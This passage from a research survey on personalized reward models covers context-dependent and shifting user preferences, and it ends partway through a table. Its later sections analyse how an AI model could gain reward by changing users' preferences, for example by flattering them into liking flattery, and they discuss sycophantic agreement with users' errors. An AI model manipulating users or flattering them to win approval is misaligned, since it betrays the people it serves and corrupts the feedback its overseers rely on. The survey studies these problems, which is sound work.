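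*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) conveys the context through examples. The reward model takes a few comparisons, possibly from other prompts, that all follow one criterion, and estimates a distribution over the probability that one new response is better than another. This suits criteria that people can recognize but not describe, if the examples share a criterion.

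### Stored preferences in the wrong situation

Assistants with long-term memory now face this problem in ordinary use. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a memory of a user's tastes, such as a liking for jokes and emojis, and asked them to write messages to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers. Every model could recall the preferences perfectly. GPT-5.2 applied 87% of the suitable preferences but also 41% of the unsuitable ones, while Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the suitable ones and 86% of the unsuitable ones. Telling the models to use only appropriate preferences lowered the share of unsuitable ones applied to 22% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, and only slightly reduced their use of suitable ones. Turning on explicit reasoning in two other models made them apply more of both the suitable and the unsuitable preferences.

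Human annotators decided which preferences suited which recipient, and kept only clear cases. The test therefore measures agreement with shared norms, which correspond to a reward r(x,y,c) common to everyone. It can miss individual exceptions, such as a comedian who might want a funny letter to the bank.

Newer models have not solved the problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and request, but the preference suits only one of them. When the models wrote their own answers, they handled both situations properly in 4% to 18% of pairs and used the preference in both in 71% to 92%. They did better when choosing from four prepared replies, with success rates of 24% to 66%.

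In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when choosing from a list, but when writing its own answer, it advised waiting and going to another shop. Lu and colleagues' automatic judge marked this as a failure, although a fussy enough drinker might have agreed with the advice. The scoring also counts implicit reliance on a preference as use. Even so, the gap between choosing and writing suggests that a policy won't necessarily produce the right reply just because a reward model can recognize it.

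### Preferences shared for a session

Context can also make strangers alike for a while. Xie and colleagues give the example of people using a therapy chatbot, who may all want it to behave like a helpful therapist. They needn't agree about anything else, and each may want a quite different manner when asking for help with a spreadsheet an hour later. For the length of the session,

r(x,y,c,u) ≈ r(x,y,c)

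where c is the purpose. Unlike membership of a stable group, this sharing belongs to the session. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) builds the idea into a model of recommendation systems, in which a user's type encodes their intention during a session, so one person can have different types at different times.

Pooling preference data from people with the same purpose lets a developer serve a user with no history. By the earlier approximation, if the variance among these people, v, is 0.1, their average predicts the user's preferences better than the user's own data until the user has made about 40 comparisons, far more than one session is likely to supply. This assumes that purpose accounts for most of the variation in preferences. Some people want a therapist who challenges them, and v measures the loss from giving them what the average person wants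 instead.

The purpose of a dedicated therapy app is known in advance, but a general assistant has to infer it. The assistant also has to avoid saving the therapist's manner to the user's permanent profile. Gârbacea distinguishes temporary goals, which show up within a session, from stable characteristics, which take longer to learn. According to Gârbacea, the key difficulty is telling stable signals from passing noise.

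### A new context or a wrong estimate?

Suppose a system has inferred that a user likes warm replies, but the user picks a blunt one just before a speech. The user may always like blunt replies, may want one only because of the occasion, or may have chosen carelessly. The table starts from invented probabilities for these explanations and assumes that people choose the reply they prefer 80% of the time.

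| Evidence so far | Careless choice, estimate right | Estimate wrong | Unusual occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Blunt reply before a speech | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Then a blunt reply on an ordinary day | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| Or then a warm reply on an ordinary day | 62% | 8% | 31% |
| And then a blunt reply before another speech | 29% | 14% | 57% |

A wrong estimate of the user's preferences and an unusual occasion predict the surprising choice equally well, so the developer can't tell from that choice which explanation is right. Seeing what the user chooses on an ordinary day would distinguish them. To tell an unusual occasion from carelessness, the developer needs to see what the user chooses before another speech. The data must therefore include repeated choices by the same user in recorded contexts that recur. Other users' choices also help, because if many people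 switch to blunt replies before speeches, the developer should give the context explanation a higher starting probability.

If nobody records the context, the last sequence in the table is blunt, warm, blunt, which looks like noise. Saravanan and colleagues propose a test in which people answer the same question twice. If the circumstances changed between answers, the test would count a systematic response to context as random variation.

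In *CUPID*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) built histories with the necessary structure. Simulated users reveal their preferences over eight earlier sessions, each tied to a particular person, place, tool or activity. In one example, a researcher wants papers with one collaborator to emphasize classical methods and papers with another to emphasize computational methods. Some histories include a different context in which the user has the opposite preference. In others, the user previously had the opposite preference in the same context, which indicates a lasting change.

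Ten models from 2025 or earlier had to infer which preference applied to a new request. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 56 out of 100 on a measure combining precision and recall, and 76 when given only the relevant sessions. Among low-scoring answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 86% relied on preferences from the wrong context. Most models did better when a preference had changed than when preferences differed by context, apparently because they favoured recent sessions, where the changed preference tended to appear. Favouring recent sessions would also lead a system to mistake temporary circumstances for a change in preference.

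A system can ask the user whether a request applies once or from now on. CIPHER, a method from Gao and colleagues, instead limits how widely a one-time request is applied. It uses a language model to describe the preference behind each of a user's edits and stores the description with the text being edited. For a new text, it retrieves the preferences stored with the most similar earlier texts, so an unusual edit to an email has little effect on summaries of news articles. Over 200 rounds with a user simulated by GPT-4, CIPHER's output needed less editing than that of the comparison methods, in both summarizing and email writing. The simulated user's preferences depended entirely on the type of document, which favours a method that retrieves preferences by similarity. A real user who wants no emojis anywhere might have to delete them from each kind of document before the system stopped adding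 them.

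## What is optimized when preferences change?

A person's preferences can also change for good. The nervous speaker may stop needing reassurance and start wanting blunt replies on every occasion, not only ten minutes before going on stage. The reward then needs a time index, and over T requests the objective becomes

maximize over π: Σ_t E[ r_t(x_t,y_t,u) ], where y_t ~ π( · | x_t, z_{u,t} )

The subscript t marks the time of the request, both in the reward and in the stored representation of the user, z_{u,t}. (The formula omits the penalty for departing from the reference policy, which is unchanged.) If the model's replies don't affect what the user wants, the developer only has to keep z_{u,t} up to date. If the replies do change what the user wants, the model can earn a high reward by changing the user's preferences instead of satisfying them.

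### Keeping the estimate current

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, formalize the problem of staying up to date, for agents that fetch things or shop for a user. The user has true preferences, M*_t, which the agent never observes. The agent keeps an estimate of them, M̂_t, in the form of short notes in plain language. It takes an action a_t, while a*_t is the best action under the true preferences. The objective is to minimize the number of mistakes:

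Σ_t L_t, where L_t = 1 if a_t ≠ a*_t and 0 otherwise

Suppose a user asks for their favourite drink. If the agent finds no relevant note, it asks which drink they prefer and saves the answer before acting. If it finds a note listing Coke, it brings Coke. When the user replies that they now like Sprite best, the agent rewrites the note, which changes M̂_t to M̂_{t+1}.

Clarifying questions and user corrections fix different errors. An agent with no note of the user's preference can detect that it lacks information and ask. If the note is outdated, the request doesn't seem ambiguous, so the agent brings the wrong drink and learns of the change only if the user complains.

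Liang and colleagues prove bounds on the number of mistakes. Suppose the user's preferences change K times over T requests, a fraction γ of the requests are ambiguous, and on each of those the agent can ask k questions with m equally likely answers. Then the expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

K + γ · T · m^(−k)

With 1,000 requests, five changes, 10% of requests ambiguous and two four-way questions each time, this comes to 5 + 100/16, or about 11 mistakes. Without corrections, mistakes grow in proportion to the number of requests, T, because the agent keeps using the old note. That result depends partly on the rule that the agent may ask questions only when a request is ambiguous. An agent that occasionally rechecked its confident notes could also notice a change, but it would ask some unnecessary questions.

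The bound assumes that a single correction reveals the right action. Real feedback is noisier, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give one surprising reaction relative to all the earlier feedback.

### How fast should old evidence fade?

If a user's preferences never changed, every past choice would be equally informative and the system should keep them all. If preferences can change, an old choice may not reflect what the user wants now. But a system that discards old choices quickly has few left to average, so one careless click can distort its estimate of what the user wants.

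Suppose a user chooses between warm and blunt replies, and picks the kind they prefer 80% of the time. The system takes the majority of their most recent choices as its estimate of their preference. The table shows how often that estimate is wrong.

| Choices the system remembers | No change | 3 choices after a change | 6 choices after | 11 or more choices after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
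| 5 | 6% | 35% | 6% | 6% |
| 11 | 1% | 87% | 40% | 1% |

A system that remembered everything would be even more accurate for a stable user. But if the user's preferences changed after 100 choices, the system would need roughly 100 more to adapt.

Gradual drift has a similar trade-off. Suppose the user's reward gap between the two replies takes a small random step between comparisons, with variance ω. The system updates its estimate by giving the newest comparison a weight of η and its previous estimate a weight of 1 − η, so old evidence fades steadily. As before, take 4 as the approximate error variance of one comparison. For small η, the mean squared error settles at about

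ω/(2η) + 2η

The first term is the error from reacting late, and the second is the error from reacting to noise. The best weight is η = √ω/2. If ω = 0.01, each new comparison gets a weight of 5%, and the error is 0.20. Weighting all n comparisons equally gives an error of about 4/n + ωn/3, which reaches its minimum of 0.23 after about 35 comparisons. After that, more data makes the system worse, and by 300 comparisons the error is about 1.0.

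The formula requires the developer to know how fast preferences drift. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, measure this by the total distance that preferences travel. Their system picks which sentences from a product's reviews to summarize for each shopper. The shopper's preferences are a list of weights on aspects such as durability and price, w_t, which sum to 1, and the measure is

V = Σ_t ‖ w_t − w_{t−1} ‖₁

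where the double bars add up the absolute changes in all the weights. A shopper who moves from 80% durability and 20% price to the reverse has a V of 1.2, whether the move happens at once or in twelve small steps. Liang and colleagues would count one change in the first case and twelve in the second.

Roy and colleagues update the estimated weights using one rating per summary, minus the shopper's usual rating. Suppose a shopper who usually gives 0.7 gives 0.3 to a summary that is 80% about durability and 20% about price. The difference of −0.4 counts against both aspects, but four times as much against durability, so weight shifts towards price. The shopper may have started to care more about price, or may have disliked how the summary was written. One rating isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so the system still has to average over several.

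### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested their agent on simulated users in two settings. In one, a household robot fetched or put away objects for 40 users, and in the other, an agent chose products for 20 shoppers. The agents first learned each user's preferences from feedback, then took a test without feedback. The researchers then replaced every user's preferences, let the agents learn the new ones, and tested them again. The table shows the success rates.

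| Feedback available while learning | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Answers to questions | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household setting, an agent that could only ask questions did worse after preferences changed than one with no memory. Its outdated notes hurt its performance, and it seldom asked questions because the notes seemed to contain the answer already. The same agent improved in the shopping setting, so outdated notes aren't always this harmful. Adding questions to corrections made no clear difference in the household setting after the change, since the two results were within their margins of error. It did reduce the mistakes agents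 made while first getting to know a user.

The agent's memory replaces an old note when new feedback is similar enough. This gives the latest correction all the weight, like the system in the earlier table that remembers one choice. Replacement suits these simulated users because they consistently follow written profiles, and in the shopping setting their corrections come from a fixed rule. The experiment in which SDPO adapted to a reversed preference also used a simulated user, who commented on every response. Neither study shows how to treat a complaint from a real person who is having a bad day.

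People often don't announce that their preferences have changed. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, test whether models can work it out. They write the reward as a fixed function of a changing preference state, θ_t:

r_t(x,y,u) = r(x,y; θ_t)

The state stays constant until a life event changes part of it. In one example, a user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. A model sees six months of her conversations and picks one of five responses. In most of these cases, one of the five suits her old preference.

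The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall that low because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the history. This removed questions that could be answered from the answer options alone.

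All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated response 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. So failing to update explains a fairly small part of the low scores in the main test.

A smaller test of 200 questions isolates the problem better. The researchers gave two newer models only the relevant conversations, and then added one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference.

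| What the model sees | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a stated change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing months of irrelevant text didn't help, but stating the change in preference did. The models evidently had difficulty inferring a new preference from an event, even when the event was in their input. Searching the history doesn't solve this, because a conversation about a new job may not resemble a question about how to discuss philosophy. A standard keyword search found the conversation that mentioned the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than random selection would.

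But it isn't obvious that a model should make this inference. When three people saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. They were choosing the most likely new preference, which is easier than deciding whether the preference has changed. Li and colleagues also collected evidence from real people relevant to that decision.

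Over 13 weeks, 160 participants repeatedly rated 52 everyday preferences, such as tastes in food and attitudes to risk, on a seven-point scale. They also described an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, once before the event and again two weeks later. In 17.5% of the 470 events that could be compared, two to five of those six ratings moved by at least three points. Some of that movement may come from people using the scale inconsistently. Because participants had picked preferences they expected to be affected, the rate for preferences in general could be lower. A model that ignored most life events might therefore be right about most real users but do badly on benchmark questions about preferences that changed.

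In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also find more stability than change across 1,554 trajectories, each tracing one user's engagement with one category of social-media content over about a month.

| Trajectory | Share | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced: the user keeps coming back | 77% | Rely on the preference |
| Diminishing: interest fades | 13% | Reduce its weight |
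| Emerging: a new interest grows | 8% | Notice it early |
| Bursty: a short spike | 1% | Wait for more evidence |

An emerging interest and a brief burst of interest look the same on the first day, so a system that reacts early enough to catch one will also react to the other. To build the benchmark, Jiang and colleagues had to decide how much evidence to require before accepting a preference. They accept a long-term preference only with a support score of 20 from explicit signals, such as likes, or 50 from implicit ones, such as watching a video to the end. A short-term interest, such as planning a trip, requires a score of only 3. They treat isolated contradictions as noise.

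These trajectories belong to synthetic users. To protect privacy, the dataset pools the real histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws each synthetic user from that pool. Pooling could hide one person's change of taste or make a difference between two people look like a change. Engagement also isn't the same as satisfaction, since people sometimes stop clicking on things they still like.

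In a related test, models had to answer a question after a short-term preference had expired. GPT-5.5 scored about 80% when it kept a written summary of the user, and relied on the expired preference in 25.7% of cases. With a memory that stored separate facts and retrieved those closest to the question, it scored 56.9% and relied on the expired preference in 51.4% of cases. A fact about last month's cruise is still the closest match to a question about holidays, so a system that retrieves by topic needs another way to detect outdated facts.

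### When the model changes what the user wants

So far, the user's preferences have changed for reasons unrelated to the model. If the model's replies can affect them, the objective of Liang and colleagues has an unintended solution, because the model could make fewer mistakes by persuading the user to always want Coke.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this with an extension of the Markov decision process, the standard model of acting in steps. In the ordinary version, an action moves the world from one state to another and earns a reward from a fixed function. In theirs, the action can also change the user's preference state:

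P( s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, y_t )

Here s_t is the state of the world, including the conversation so far, and y_t is the model's reply. The state θ_t covers anything that affects how the user judges a reply, including beliefs and moods. Each possible θ has its own reward function, so the same reply at the same turn can have different rewards under different θ. Even a developer who knows exactly how replies change preferences still has to choose which reward function to use.

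For example, a user might ask for feedback on their work over three turns. Each candid answer is worth 0.7 and doesn't change the user's preferences. The first flattering answer is worth 0.5, but it leads the user to like flattery, so each later one is worth 0.9.

| Policy | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answers | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Flattery, by preferences at each turn | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
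| Flattery, by initial preferences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Whether flattery wins depends on the standard used to judge it. The user does become more satisfied, so the developer can't dismiss the 0.9 as a measurement error, and even a perfect estimate of r_t would not settle which standard to use.

The totals are meaningful only if 0.5 before the change and 0.9 after it are on the same scale, which we can't confirm from comparisons. If every reward after the change were 0.3 lower, the user would make all the same choices, but flattery would have the lower total, at 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7. Even with a separate policy for each user, the developer has to compare that user's utility before and after the change.

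The result also depends on the number of turns. When each turn is scored by the user's preferences at that turn, flattery loses over one turn, ties at 1.4 over two, and wins by 8.6 to 7.0 over ten. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two preference states, predictable effects and an irreversible change. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy changes the user's preferences in a long enough conversation. The initial loss of reward occurs only once, so later gains eventually outweigh it.

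A developer could respond by training the model to optimize only one turn ahead. This removes the incentive here but creates others. Suppose flattery were worth 0.8 immediately but made the user distrust every later answer, reducing the value of each to 0.3. A model optimizing one turn ahead would flatter. Over three turns, flattery would total 1.4 and candor 2.1, so a model optimizing over all three would stay candid. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as a real case of this kind and note that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid it.

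### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows how each one applies to the choice between three candid answers and three flattering ones, assuming the user's preferences would not have changed without the model.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each reply | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user has at that turn | Flattery, 2.3 to 2.1 | Favours making users easier to please |
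| Final reward | Those the user has at the end | Flattery, 2.7 to 2.1 | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the user had at the start | Candour, 2.1 to 1.5 | Can prevent users from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the model | Candour, 2.1 to 1.5 | Gives no weight to better preferences that the model could help the user reach |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that turn, but the model may not alter their course | Candour, because the constraint rules out flattery | Forbids helpful influence too |
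| Myopic reward | Those at that turn, with no look ahead | Candour, 0.7 to 0.5 | Allows clickbait and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Requires the designer to judge what is good for the user |
| ParetoUD | All sets the user could come to have | Depends on the baseline | Often permits only doing nothing |

Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time approximately optimize the real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Standard preference training of language models is closer to the final reward, since annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Flattery earns a higher final reward even for a single reply, 0.9 against 0.7.

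Fitting a reward once and then optimizing it over long conversations resembles optimizing the person's initial reward. This can cause harm even though the model gains nothing by changing the preferences used to evaluate it. If the developer fits the reward to someone who already believes conspiracy theories, the best policy keeps supplying such theories and draws the person back in if they lose interest. Retraining may not help, because a person whom the model has kept interested in conspiracy theories will express the same preference again.

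Optimizing for a user's initial preferences can even mean changing the user into someone who regrets the change. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A model that optimizes for his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he becomes.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious of the eight. It requires a policy to be at least as good as the model doing nothing, by the standards of every preference state the user could reach. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it picks one that cannot be improved by the standards of one state without becoming worse by those of another.

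What the rule permits depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means giving no answer, which is worth 0 to everyone, the rule permits flattery, because flattery is worth 1.5 even under the initial preferences. The rule then allows the influence it is supposed to prevent. If doing nothing means keeping an existing candid assistant, any flattery is worth less than that baseline under the initial preferences, so the rule permits only the baseline. This would also block a change that the user might later be grateful for.

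Suppose the same numbers described a language tutor instead. Translating everything for a student is worth 0.7 a turn, while making the student speak the language is worth 0.5 at first and 0.9 once the student has come to enjoy it. Many people would want the tutor to make the student speak, although they would not want the assistant to flatter. Any rule based only on these rewards and transitions treats the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, in which unwelcome influence can seem desirable if the same mathematics describes a different situation.

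### Whose preferences over time should count?

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the choice with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food.

The case for following her initial preferences is that she foresaw this moment and gave instructions for it, and that the assistant had no chance to shape those preferences. However, people can change their minds for good reasons, and someone who starts therapy with unhealthy patterns of thought shouldn't have a chatbot that defends those patterns forever.

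One reason to use her current preferences is that she is the one who will eat the meal. Ignoring them means overruling an adult about her own life because of preferences she no longer fully holds. Current preferences are a good standard when new circumstances changed the preference, as with the new chief executive who wants direct answers, but a poor one when the assistant caused the change, because the assistant then helps to choose the standard by which it is judged.

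Later preferences draw on experience, so an author who resents candid criticism today may be grateful for it in a year. But suppose the assistant learns that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She may later sincerely approve of a result that would have horrified her before. Her approval can't show that the assistant's influence was acceptable, because that influence produced the approval.

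Reflective preferences are those Alice would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. They seem to favor the tutor over the flatterer, since on reflection most people would probably rather learn a language than become dependent on praise. Carroll and colleagues treat reflective preferences as a privileged reward and cite attempts to correct for cognitive biases as an example. But nobody observes these preferences. Alice may never come to hold them, in which case no amount of feedback would reveal them, and the developer could easily substitute their own views.

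Current preferences are the natural default unless the model caused the change, in which case current and later preferences can't be the only test. It would help to ask users in advance about the change itself, for example whether they would want to become someone who needs praise. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism can't express such a preference directly, because its reward functions score replies and states of the world, not the move from one set of preferences to another. They doubt that any single objective is right for every case, but point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without one. Some developers instead add rules against manipulation, which limit the policy regardless of the objective.

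### Does training on approval change people?

In the flattery example, training has to favour flattery, and flattery has to change what users like. There is better evidence for the first step than for the second. OpenAI said that in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025, it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Liang and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that they co-wrote, one linking preference training to untruthful behaviour and one proposing that people judge replies with simulated hindsight. Carroll and colleagues regard flattery by language models as consistent with their analysis, but a model can flatter people who already enjoy flattery without changing what they like.

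Carroll and colleagues define a model as influencing users if their preferences develop differently than they would have without it. Testing for this influence requires a comparison group, because preferences also change on their own, as the 13-week survey suggests. Researchers could randomly assign people to a candid or a flattering assistant and have them rate the same kinds of answers before and after several weeks of use. The benchmarks for changing preferences can't provide this evidence because their users' preferences follow a script or a recorded history, regardless of what the tested model says.

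## What limits are set on satisfying a user's preferences?

A developer shouldn't satisfy some preferences, even if they are stable, correctly estimated and entirely the user's own. For example, the nervous speaker might want to double the dose of a prescribed sedative before going on stage. Satisfying a preference can also harm people who never use the model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls them indirect stakeholders and gives the example of patients whose doctor takes clinical notes with a model. Nothing in r(x,y,u) represents the patients' interests, so the developer has to add a term for them or limit the policy.

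### Five rules for one request

Suppose the speaker asks how to get through tomorrow's speech, and the model can suggest three things. The numbers below are invented, and harm(x,y) estimates the damage a response does to anyone, including the user.

| Suggestion | Personal reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A breathing exercise | 1 | 0 |
| Rehearsing through the night | 2 | 0.1 |
| Doubling the dose of the sedative | 3 | 5 |

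The next table applies five rules to these numbers. In its last column, every personal reward is five times as large, as happens to the fitted reward if the speaker chooses more consistently, with κ = 5 instead of 1. For the reference penalty, we assume the reference policy makes the three suggestions 60%, 39.9% and 0.1% of the time.

| Rule | Objective | Original rewards | Rewards five times as large |
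|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximize E[ r − λ · harm ], with λ = 1 | Rehearsing | Doubling the dose |
| Ceiling on average harm | Maximize E[ r ] subject to E[ harm ] ≤ 0.15 | Rehearsing 99%, doubling the dose 1% | The same |
| Ceiling on each response | Maximize E[ r ] using only responses with harm ≤ 1 | Rehearsing | Rehearsing |
| Strict priority | Minimize E[ harm ], then maximize E[ r ] among the policies that tie | Breathing exercise | Breathing exercise |
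| Reference penalty | Maximize E[ r ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), with β = 1 | Doubling the dose 0.4% of the time | Doubling the dose 27% of the time |

Under a weighted sum, the policy accepts another unit of harm only if it gains at least λ units of personal reward. Doubling the dose scores 3 − 5 = −2, while rehearsing scores 1.9. With the larger rewards, doubling the dose scores 10 and rehearsing 9.9, although the speaker has no more at stake than before. Capping personal rewards would help, because a large enough λ could then outweigh any reward for a response this harmful.

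A ceiling on average harm gives the same result whatever the scale of the rewards. The developer can enforce it by raising λ until the average falls below the ceiling, so the exchange rate adjusts to the size of the rewards. But a ceiling on the average still permits rare severe cases. The best policy here suggests the double dose as often as the ceiling allows, which is about 1% of the time, or 10,000 times in a million such requests. If the average is also taken across users, all the harm can fall on a few people who get dangerous answers every time.

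With a ceiling on each response, no personal reward can justify the double dose. But this protection depends on the harm estimate. If the estimate for the double dose were 0.9 instead of 5, the policy would suggest it every time, because it has the highest reward. The rule also ignores the benefits of any response whose estimated harm is above the ceiling, so it could block a risky treatment that is a patient's best chance. Training alone can't ensure that a forbidden response never appears, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. The developer also has to check finished responses.

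Under strict priority, no personal gain can justify even a tiny increase in harm, so personal preferences only break ties. When harm is estimated to many decimal places, exact ties are rare, and random error in the estimate determines which harmless response is chosen. A developer can avoid this by treating all responses below some level of harm as tied, which turns the rule into a ceiling on the harm of each response.

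The reference penalty limits how much more likely training can make any response. If personal rewards span a range R, the best policy gives a response at most exp(R/β) times its reference probability. That is about 7 times with the original rewards and about 22,000 times with the larger ones. Because the penalty doesn't depend on harm, it restricts an unusual but harmless style as much as equally rare dangerous advice, and it does nothing to reduce harmful responses that the reference policy already gives often.

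### Who sets the limits?

Guan and colleagues describe, without a formula, a hierarchy in which helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness set the boundaries for personal preferences. Ethical principles determine the weights on these common values, and users' feedback determines the trade-offs among personal preferences. The boundaries suggest a limit on each response, but the weights suggest that the common values can be traded off against one another.

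One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to set a boundary. Asked what happens after death, the system gives one user a biological account and another user comfort based on the Bible. The religious answer is honest as an account of what Christians believe, but people disagree about whether it would be honest as a statement of fact, so honesty can't serve as a neutral limit here.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, divide the limits among three parties. The law forbids some content outright, such as incitement to genocide. Each provider then adds its own restrictions, for reasons that can include ethics, community norms and profit. Users decide whatever is left, such as reading level and style, and can't override the restrictions above them. In the notation used here, a user's policy has to belong to

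Π = Π_law ∩ Π_provider

The limits set by the law and the provider are constraints, because they rule out some policies but don't determine which of the rest is best. These limits differ between providers, so one may allow "anti-woke" jokes while another may permit only centrist political positions.

A limit applies to many people, so setting it means combining their preferences. Suppose 40% of people want a ceiling of 0 on each response's harm, 35% want 1 and 25% want 5. The median is 1, so the model suggests rehearsing to the speaker. It would suggest the breathing exercise under the strictest ceiling and the double dose under the most permissive. Letting each user choose their own ceiling doesn't solve this, since limits exist partly to protect other people.

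In practice, a small group often sets these limits. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) cites one project in which five contractors supplied half of the feedback and another in which about 20 people supplied 80%. Ziems and colleagues add that annotators often apply values that a manager or client chose.

Even a widely accepted value needs a definition, and a language model may write it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a model write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained small Llama models on each rubric and on one that rewarded the opposite value. Models trained on the original rubrics wrongly agreed with users 39.9%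 of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral rubric. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to increase wrongful agreement, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

### Keeping facts the same for everyone

Factual accuracy seems an easier limit to agree on. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, require that if a question has a correct answer, y*, the responses a_i and a_j given to any two social groups satisfy

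Truth(a_i) = Truth(a_j) = y*

Personalization is allowed to change the style of a response, but not the answer it gives. In a 2024 study, a model answered 62% of questions correctly with the persona of an Obama supporter and 54% with that of a Trump supporter.

Although the definition is a strict requirement, TriAlign pursues it through a weighted sum. The reward for group i's response is

r_i = truth_i + λ_pref · style_i − λ_cons · | truth_i − average truth |

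Here truth_i measures correctness, style_i measures how well the response suits the group, and the average covers all the groups that received the same question. A wrong answer can therefore score higher than a correct one if its style reward is large enough. The consistency term can also lower the score of a correct answer. Suppose truth is scored 0 or 1, style scores are equal, and seven of eight groups have the wrong answer. The eighth group's response then scores 1 − 7λ_cons/8 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the wrong answer scores higher when λ_cons is above about 1.14.

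Nguyen and colleagues generated training data by simulating conversations in which eight assistants answered the same question, each for a person from a different social group. After each of up to four rounds, a language model compared the answers and pointed out inconsistencies. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on the responses, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. To favour groups with low total rewards, they also added the logarithm of each group's total to the objective. Raising a total from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.12.

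The table shows results for prompts that stated the user's preferred style. The two-step method resembles strict priority for truth because it first writes an answer without information about the user, then adapts the answer's style.

| Test | Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (mathematics) | Original model | 32.8% | 26.7% | 69.1% |
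| | Two-step | 48.2% | 42.3% | 18.0% |
| | TriAlign | 46.7% | 43.3% | 69.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Original model | 75.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| | Two-step | 76.9% | 75.5% | 41.7% |
| | TriAlign | 83.1% | 75.7% | 69.7% |

The two-step method raised accuracy and made it more equal across groups, but lost most of the personalization in mathematics. TriAlign kept the style and improved accuracy, but its answers were still far from consistent across groups. On MMLU-Pro, its worst-served group was 7.4 points below its average, compared with 8.1 for the original model. Stating a preferred style also lowered accuracy in mathematics, from 47.7% to 32.8% for the original model and from 51.1% to 46.7% for TriAlign. The personas were synthetic, and GPT-4o both created the style preferences and judged whether responses met them.

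### Do models agree more with users they know?

In those tests, the user asked a question without proposing a wrong answer. Agreeing with users' errors is a separate risk. *OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes between accepting a user's false statements, confirming memories that the assistant doesn't have, and always taking the user's side in moral dilemmas. Personalization itself creates the problem of confirming false memories, because users expect the assistant to remember them.

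Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to invite unwarranted agreement with a particular synthetic user. Their grader checked whether each claim deserved agreement, so endorsing a true claim didn't count as a failure. The table shows the change in the rate of inappropriate agreement relative to sending the message alone.

| What the model saw before the message | Change in percentage points |
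|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 |
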